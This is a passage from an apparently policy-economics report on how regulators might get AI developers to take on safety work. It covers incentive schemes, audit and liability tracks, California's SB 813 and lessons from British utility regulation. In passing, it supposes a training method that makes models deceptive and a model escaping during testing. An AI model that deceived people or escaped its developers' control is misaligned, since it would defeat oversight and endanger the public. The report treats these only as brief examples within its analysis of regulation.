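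There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between a safe option, which moved them forward one step, and an unsafe one, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

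A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The incentives resemble those in Gan's model. In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 60%, each player gets 59 points if both are always safe. If both are always unsafe, they still tie, but each can expect only 27. But a player who makes a single unsafe choice against a safe rival finishes half a step ahead, takes the whole prize and can expect about 103.

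From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, where the figure was 64%. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. One reason the maximum risk mattered so little may be that a player needs only one more unsafe choice than the rival to win.

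The positive findings come from analyses that the researchers call exploratory. The clearest finding is that people copied their rivals. Their odds of making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival had made one, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those who were behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but this result is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, the estimates suggest that those ahead were more likely to choose it again. The simpler versions of the analysis, which average over these situations, show no sign that falling behind made players choose the unsafe option more often.

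The setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt rivals and the public. So the experiment is some evidence that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but hardly any evidence that a regulator should watch laggards more closely than leaders.

### Joining and following the rules

A developer that dislikes a scheme may be able to move its training to another country, refuse to sign, or sign and break the rules in secret. The regulator therefore has to make joining more attractive than staying out, and following the rules more attractive than cheating. A larger fine discourages cheating but can also discourage joining, because auditors sometimes wrongly accuse honest developers.

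Let V be what membership is worth to a developer, for instance through access to government customers, and C the cost of following the rules. Let O be what it could earn by staying out, and G what it would gain by cheating on top of saving C. As in the audits of reports, p and f are the chances of detection and false accusation, and F is the fine. An honest developer joins if

V − C − f·F ≥ O

and a member follows the rules if

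(p − f)·F ≥ C + G

In the next table, p is 50% and f is 5%. The figures are in millions of dollars and are invented for a case in which capable developers gain more from membership, but also more from leaving and from cheating.

| Developer | V | C | O | G | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine an honest member accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap-high | 60 | 15 | 26 | 15 | 67 | 380 |
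| Costly-high | 60 | 30 | 26 | 15 | 100 | 80 |
| Cheap-low | 30 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 400 |
| Costly-low | 30 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 31 | 300 |

A fine of $90 million keeps three of the developers in the scheme and honest. No fine does both for costly-high, one of the two developers with the greatest need. It joins and cheats if the fine is below $98 million, and stays out if the fine is higher. A regulator that judged the scheme by its membership would prefer the lower fine, even though costly-high doesn't follow the rules in either case.

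Better audits can help where fines alone can't. If auditors caught 70% of cheats instead of 50%, any fine between $69 million and $80 million would keep costly-high in the scheme and honest. Halving the rate of false accusations would also work.

The regulator could instead make membership more attractive, but if it can't tell developers apart, it may have to pay all of them more. In the first menu based on Garrett and Panova's model, costly-high earned nothing and cheap-high earned $2.25 million. Suppose both could earn $3 million abroad. To keep costly-high, the regulator must pay it $3 million more, and the other three developers can then get the same increase by posing as costly-high. If the developers do the same amounts of work as before, the regulator's average payoff falls from 12.75 to 9.75. If the regulator pays the extra money only when the safety work proves necessary, the low-need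 developers gain less by posing as costly-high, and the average payoff is 10.75.

Participation also depends on who else has joined. If half of costly-high's $30 million cost comes from losing business to developers outside the scheme, its cost falls to $15 million once every rival has joined, and the fines that work for cheap-high also work for it. A scheme that took effect only after all the leading developers had signed might therefore attract companies that would never sign first.

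Labs are still tempted to cheat even when all of them belong to the scheme. In Gan's model, a lab that secretly finished a month ahead of the common rule's pace would gain about 2.75% of its stake and lose less than 0.1% to the extra danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, as Gan notes.

The accord has no fines and few exclusive benefits, so developers risk little by joining it or by cheating. Staying out may also carry some risk. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If courts took that view, a developer outside the accord could face liability for skipping audits that its rivals carried out.

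### When one developer knows something about another's risk

A developer may also learn things that matter for its rivals' systems. For example, if it finds that a common training method makes models deceptive, every company using that method needs more safety work than the regulator thought.

In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001), the economists Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved that the first-best then generally cannot be achieved. In a simple example, a regulator will let either developer A or developer B release a new kind of agent this year. B would earn $10 million, minus any harm from a flaw that A has already fixed in its own system. Only A knows how much harm the flaw would do and how much its own release would earn.

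| What A knows | A's earnings if it releases | Harm from the flaw at B | B's earnings minus harm | Who should release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 7 | 1 | 9 | B |
| Second case | 5 | 6 | 4 | A |

The regulator can charge for the right to release, but how much A will pay depends only on its own earnings. If the price is low enough for A to accept in the second case, A will also accept it in the first, when B should release instead. Asking A about the flaw doesn't help, because A will describe whichever flaw gets it the better deal.

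The problem arises because A has private information about both its earnings and the flaw, and weighs them differently from society. If its earnings were public, A would have no reason to lie about the flaw, and if the flaw were public, the regulator could set the right price for each case.

According to the theorem, this happens for almost every way in which information with several dimensions could affect the participants' payoffs. The theorem assumes that one participant's information matters to others, that participants' information is statistically independent, and that money simply adds to each participant's payoff. It also assumes that payments can depend on reports but not on what happens later. Under these conditions, the result holds even if the regulator has unlimited money and nobody can leave. It rules out only a scheme that always picks the right developer, so one that usually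 does may still be well worth having.

One way around the theorem is to base payments on evidence that arrives after release, as the economist Claudio Mezzetti showed in 2004. Suppose the regulator promises to pay A whatever B earns, minus the harm, if B releases. In the first case A can expect $9 million from B's release and $7 million from its own, so it lets B release. In the second it can expect $4 million from B's release and $5 million from its own, so it prefers to release. The regulator could recover some of the expense with an entry fee. It would also have to measure the harm from B's release accurately, which is much harder for a rare catastrophe than for a common fault.

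### Checking one report against another

The theorem's assumption of independence is also doubtful for AI. Developers hire from the same pool of experts, buy similar chips and often use similar methods, so one company's costs are evidence about another's. In 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how a seller can use this kind of correlation to take away buyers' information rents. A regulator could do the same to developers.

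In the model where costs were 1 or 2 per unit and the regulator knew need, it had to leave cheap-high $9 million to get honest reports from the two high-need developers at the first-best amounts. Its highest possible average payoff from them was 24. If two such developers report at the same time and their costs match 80% of the time, the regulator can add a bet for any developer that reports high costs. It pays that developer $3 million if the rival also reports high costs and charges it $12 million if the rival reports low ones.

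A developer with high costs breaks even on the bet on average, since 0.8 × 3 equals 0.2 × 12. A developer with low costs thinks its rival probably has low costs too, so it would lose an average of $9 million on the bet, which cancels the gain from lying. The regulator therefore no longer has to leave a rent, and its payoff rises to the first-best of 27.

The bets grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If costs matched only 55% of the time, the regulator would have to pay $40.5 million and charge $49.5 million, and an honest high-cost developer would lose the bet 45% of the time. Few start-ups could survive that loss, and Garrett and Panova's rule against losses would forbid even the smaller bet. The regulator also has to know the correlation, which nobody has measured for AI safety costs. The correlation is probably stronger for the price of testing than for the cost of delay, which depends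 on each company's products.

Collusion is a more basic threat, because two low-cost developers can agree to report high costs. Each then keeps the $9 million from lying and wins $3 million on the bet, so both do better than if the regulator had never compared their reports. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 2000 that, in a model with two participants, the possibility of collusion prevents a regulator from taking away all the rent even when the participants' information is correlated.

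The regulator can try to give colluders a reason to break their agreement. If it collects the $12 million charge and pays it to the developer that reported low costs, a colluder that breaks the agreement earns $12 million, the same as it would by keeping it. A slightly larger reward would make breaking it more profitable. Honest low-cost developers would then earn $2.4 million on average, so the regulator's payoff would be about 25.8, still above 24. But this works best on developers that meet only once, because those that report every year can later punish one that broke the agreement.

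Few companies work at the frontier, and the accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings may spread good practice, but they would also give the companies a chance to agree on what to tell a regulator about their costs. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A regulator that planned to compare developers' reports would have to collect them separately, and should check some of them against invoices and computing records that the companies had not prepared for the regulator.

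## What happens when firms are offered a choice of regulatory regimes?

A regulator can let developers choose between whole regimes instead of offering them different amounts of safety work. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece from March 2026, the economist Roland Fryer criticised lawmakers for regulating firms whose costs and motives they often can't observe. He works with companies that have abandoned hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms chose candidates more on merit than people did.

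aritang's summary, *WSJ Opinion* (2026), describes the two tracks of Fryer's alternative. On the audit track, a company opens itself fully to a certified auditor and gets lighter rules in return. On the liability track, it discloses nothing but must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. A safe company should have little to lose from an audit, while a dangerous one should fear what an auditor would discover and choose liability. The regulator would then learn from each company's choice whether it is dangerous.

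### Two tracks and two hidden traits

This works if companies differ only in risk. Suppose a company with risk x, the chance that its systems do serious harm in a year, expects to pay 50x for problems that an auditor finds. It also pays a to open its records, which covers staff time and the danger of leaking trade secrets. The liability track costs it 10 in insurance and legal fees, plus 20x in damages. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The company chooses the audit track if a + 50x is less than 10 + 20x, which means

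x < (10 − a)/30

If all companies had the same a, every company on the audit track would be safer than every company on the liability track. But the cutoff depends on a. It is 0.30 for a company with a = 1 and 0.10 for one with a = 7.

| Company | Cost of audit track | Cost of liability track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.12, a = 1 | 7 | 12.4 | Audit |
| Risk 0.20, a = 1 | 11 | 14 | Audit |
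| Risk 0.12, a = 7 | 13 | 12.4 | Liability |
| Risk 0.20, a = 7 | 17 | 14 | Liability |

If these four companies are equally common, the average risk is 0.16 on both tracks. A regulator can therefore learn from their choices which companies find transparency expensive, but not which are dangerous. If only the second and third companies existed, a regulator that took the audit track as a sign of safety would mistake the more dangerous company for the safer one.

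The regulator could fix this by subsidizing transparency. Suppose it reimburses each company's a and charges everyone on the audit track a flat fee of 5. The cutoff is then 0.17 for every company, so those with a risk of 0.12 choose audits and those with a risk of 0.20 choose liability. However, companies would have a reason to overstate their expenses, and they couldn't bill for their fear of a leak. A secure public testing facility might reduce that fear directly.

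Harsher consequences for what auditors find would also help, because a company's choice of track would then depend more on its risk than on a. If the audit track cost a + 110x and the liability track cost 18 + 20x, the cutoffs would be 0.19 and 0.12, and all four companies would choose the right track. But every company would pay more than before, so some might leave.

Small companies create another difficulty because they can't lose more than their assets on the liability track. A company with $8 million in assets and an a of 1 would leave the audit track once its risk passed 0.14, whereas a rich company with the same a would stay until 0.30. The liability track would therefore attract risky companies that could not pay for the harm they did, unless the regulator required them to carry insurance.

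According to the summary, some companies, such as start-ups, don't know how risky they are. The audit track has an advantage here. A company with an a of 7 that wrongly believed its risk was 0.05 would choose audits, and the auditor would correct that estimate.

### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different choice, building on Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. Developers could opt in to yearly audits by a government-licensed private body. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer in tort, the law of compensation for injuries, when a customer misused its model. Developers would still be liable for harm they caused themselves, for instance if a model escaped during testing, and would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

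Ball argues that this would suit a technology with so many uses, because nobody can sue a telephone company over a fraud committed by phone. He also thinks lawsuits tend to target the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault.

The offer is worth most to developers that expect large damages, so it could attract those with the greatest need for safety work. In the first version of the example, each of the four developers expects to pay for half the harm it causes. Suppose that without safety work, a high-need developer would cause $40 million in expected harm and a low-need one $10 million, all from misuse. Certification requires 4 units of safety work and removes all liability.

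Cost to each developer, in millions of dollars, counting both safety work and damages:

| Developer | Staying out | Certified, full protection | Certified, half protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap-high | 15.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Costly-high | 17.75 | 16 | 20 |
| Cheap-low | 4.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Costly-low | 4.75 | 16 | 16.5 |

With full protection, only the two high-need developers join the voluntary scheme. The average gain to society is 6.56, compared with 5.63 under liability alone and 6.67 under a standard graded by known need. The scheme does nearly as well as the graded standard, even though the regulator doesn't know each developer's need.

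If certification removes only half of the liability, costly-high does not take part and the gain falls to 6.25. Ball considers a weaker protection of this kind, a *rebuttable presumption*, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim produces evidence that it did not. He accepts that some companies might then not take part.

The result depends on the private bodies being strict. If certification required only 2 units, all four developers would join and do exactly 2. Cheap-high would do less than it did under the threat of lawsuits, and the gain would fall to 5.0, lower than with no scheme.

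To prevent this, Ball would let the government revoke the licence of a negligent private body, which would end the protection from lawsuits of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax body that also certified careless rivals. He calls this a blunt instrument, and it might be too blunt to use at the frontier, where revoking one licence could expose most of the leading developers to lawsuits at once.

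### What California enacted

The first version of California's SB 813 was similar to Ball's proposal. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier under it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that this version protected developers of certified systems from nearly all claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. It went further than Ball's proposal by also protecting anyone who used the system. If a company noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software and put the cars on the road anyway, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars could not sue either the company or the developer.

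The committee warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards, and that certified companies would do the minimum. In response, SB 813's author replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions dropped the presumption too. By January 2026 the industry group TechNet was objecting that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

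The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone later sues a developer for harm, the fact that it was audited under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

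This is a small reward. In opposing the first version, the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could consider a company's compliance with good standards without a new law. In the example, developers would have almost no reason to do the extra work, so the outcome would be close to that of liability alone.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-2026 version of the bill would have created two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance and another for systems that substantially exceeded it. The signed law does not include these levels, which would have let customers distinguish developers that did the minimum from those that did more.

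Developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or to comply with another law that requires one, such as Illinois's. The state agency must try to avoid duplicate audits. Uptake can't be measured yet. The law takes effect in January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the agency has until the start of 2028 to write its criteria.

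### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Guerreiro and colleagues use the term for the compulsory, capped first stage of their two-stage rule. Most real sandboxes are voluntary, but no developer in their model would volunteer for a cap it could avoid.

A voluntary sandbox therefore has to offer something that companies can't get outside it. The EU's AI Act protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, although they stay liable for damage to others. Britain's financial regulator, which pioneered the idea in 2016, received 146 applications in its first two rounds and accepted 50. Financial firms need authorisation to do business, so help with getting it was valuable. In Utah, an agreement with the state lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions,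 which the usual rules would prevent.

These examples suggest that sandboxes attract companies when existing rules restrict their products, which has little to do with how dangerous the products are. American frontier developers don't need permission to release a model, so a sandbox can offer them very little.

### Menus for British utilities

Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, and Ofgem, which regulates energy networks in Britain, both offered companies the kind of menu of terms that economists recommend, to find out what running each network would cost. A company that spent less than its allowance kept part of the saving and returned the rest to customers. Oxera's *Ofwat's methodology for PR14* (2013) explains that a company could keep a larger share if it forecast low costs. A company that expected to save a lot should therefore have chosen a low forecast, and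 one with high costs should have preferred the safer terms that came with a high forecast.

Anglian Water wrote *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) to influence Ofwat's next review. The paper shows how little the 2014 menu rewarded an accurate forecast. The table sets Ofwat's estimate of a company's costs at 100.

| Actual cost | Reward if the company forecast 100 | Reward if it forecast the actual cost |
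|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 90 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 85 | 7.50 | 7.73 |

A company that could do the work for 90 gained 5 by doing so and only another 0.10 by saying in advance that it could. By these figures, its share of savings rose from about 50% to 52%. The profit surface described earlier was almost flat in this case, so every option was nearly as good as the best one. The loss from a wrong forecast also grows with the square of the error, so small errors cause almost no loss.

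Ofwat let companies change their menu positions after it published its final decisions, but 21 of the 28 positions in its published table stayed the same. Two of the companies that moved told Anglian they did so to keep their figures simple for stakeholders. When Anglian surveyed the industry, 11 of the 12 companies that replied rated the importance of their menu choice at 1 or 2 out of 5. One said that it "made trivial difference to the numbers".

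Ofwat also offered the choice too late to learn companies' costs from it. A menu can get companies to reveal their costs only if they choose before they see the regulator's own estimate, but Ofwat let them choose afterwards, when nothing they revealed could change its estimate. Anglian argues that this order can still encourage companies to set themselves harder targets, but that no menu can both do this and get them to reveal their costs.

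A cruder incentive seems to have worked better. Ofwat graded each company's business plan, rewarded the best ones and made companies with poor plans resubmit them. Ten of the 12 companies rated this incentive 4 or 5, and several said that avoiding a poor grade mattered more to them than earning a top one. Companies responded to the incentive without knowing the criteria or the size of the reward. Anglian therefore urged Ofwat to drop menus, which it considered too weak and complicated, and added that a stronger menu would encourage gaming.

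Ofwat replaced the menu for its 2019 review. Under the new rules, companies with efficient plans kept a larger share of their savings, according to Oxera's *Ofwat's PR19 methodology* (2018). This drew the opposite complaint, that companies felt pushed to request too little money to get better terms. Ofwat replied in *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) that there is no evidence they cut their requests below an efficient level.

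Ofgem's version was the Information Quality Incentive. According to Utility Week, Ofgem combined each company's forecast with its own estimate, which it weighted more heavily, and set the company's share of savings by how far the company's forecast was from the result. Ofgem decided to remove the incentive from its next price controls, saying it had failed.

Ofgem still pursues this aim. Oxera (2020) reports that, for electricity distribution, Ofgem proposed to reward ambitious business plans and to set companies' shares of savings according to how confident it was in the cost estimates. Its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) still has a chapter on "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives". The main change is that the regulator now judges a company's plan and assigns the terms, whereas under a menu the company chooses them.

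### American programmes for good performers

Two American agencies offered lighter oversight to sites that could show they did better than the law required. The Environmental Protection Agency ran its National Environmental Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. Members needed a good compliance record, a system for managing their environmental effects and a promise to improve further. In return they got public recognition, fewer routine inspections and somewhat less paperwork.

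The agency's inspector general reported in 2007 that only two of 30 sampled members had kept all their promises. Most members, but not all, did better than average on compliance and toxic releases. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who studied the programme after it closed, found that members stood out more for their willingness to engage with government and their communities than for their environmental performance. In Fryer's terms, the sites that joined may have had a low a.

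The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Worksites with strong safety systems and low injury rates can join and then avoid routine inspections. Arbel cited the low injury rates at member sites, but these partly reflect the entry requirements. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2009 that the agency had not properly assessed the programme's effects, and that some sites remained members after they stopped meeting its standards.

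Both programmes were better at admitting members than at checking them later. Once an agency has praised a company as a leader, expelling it embarrasses both. The agency also inspects members less often, so it has fewer chances to notice that they have changed. An AI regulator would face this problem sooner, because a developer that deserved light treatment for one model may release a much more capable one within months.

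### Why firms hide good news

A company may also turn down good terms because of what accepting them would reveal. Soviet planners tended to raise the target of any factory that beat its plan, so managers learned not to beat it by much. Economists call this the *ratchet effect* because the target only moves up.

Suppose a developer finds a way to do its required tests in four weeks instead of eight, and each week of delay costs it $5 million. If it uses the new method openly, it saves $20 million on its next release. The regulator then notices that testing is faster and requires twice as much, so later releases take eight weeks again. If the developer instead pretends that the tests still take eight weeks and uses the spare staff time for other work worth $8 million per release, it gains $24 million over three releases, which is $4 million more than it would gain by using the method openly.

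The regulator's response is reasonable, because the right amount of safety work does rise when that work gets cheaper, but the regulator needs to wait before responding. If it promised to leave the requirement unchanged for three releases, using the method openly would be worth $60 million. British price controls include a similar promise, with terms fixed for several years and companies keeping part of their savings until the next review. Even so, Anglian suggests that some water companies refused to lower their forecasts at the last stage because doing so might have implied that their first plans were not their best offers.

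A developer that shows its model is harmless can expect lighter duties, while one that shows its model would be easy to make safer can expect heavier ones. Regulators should therefore expect developers to say a lot about how safe their models are and very little about how easy it would be to make them safer.

One remedy is to base a company's target on what other companies achieve, so that its own success doesn't count against it. This suits 18 water companies better than three or four frontier developers, each of which has a large effect on the average. But a leading developer might welcome a tighter rule that raised its rivals' costs more than its own. Under California's new law, the state must revise its criteria as best practices emerge, which could reward such a developer if the criteria ever become compulsory.

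### How far the lessons apply to AI

The British menus had several advantages that an AI scheme would lack. A water company can't move its pipes abroad, so it had to choose an option from the menu. Ofwat could also compare many similar companies doing work that changes slowly, yet Anglian found a widespread lack of confidence in Ofwat's cost models. An AI regulator would have fewer companies to compare and much less history. The failure of the British menus is therefore discouraging, but it doesn't show that menus can't work, because the 2014 version gave companies almost no reward for choosing well.

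The American programmes are closer to the opt-in schemes for AI, since companies could ignore them without penalty. They offered small rewards and attracted members for reasons other than good performance. California's law has the same weakness. Ball's original offer is much more valuable, but it replaces the threat of lawsuits with certificates whose quality nobody has tested.

Reputation might provide some of the incentive, as it did for water companies when Ofwat graded their business plans. AI companies already receive public safety grades, but when xAI's score fell, no regulator required it to submit a better plan.

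The timing of the choice could also be a problem. The regulator could learn about need from a developer's choice of track only if the developer chose before seeing the regulator's assessment of its model. Because AISI and other outside testers publish results for leading models, developers would have to choose before release, when they know least about what their systems can do.
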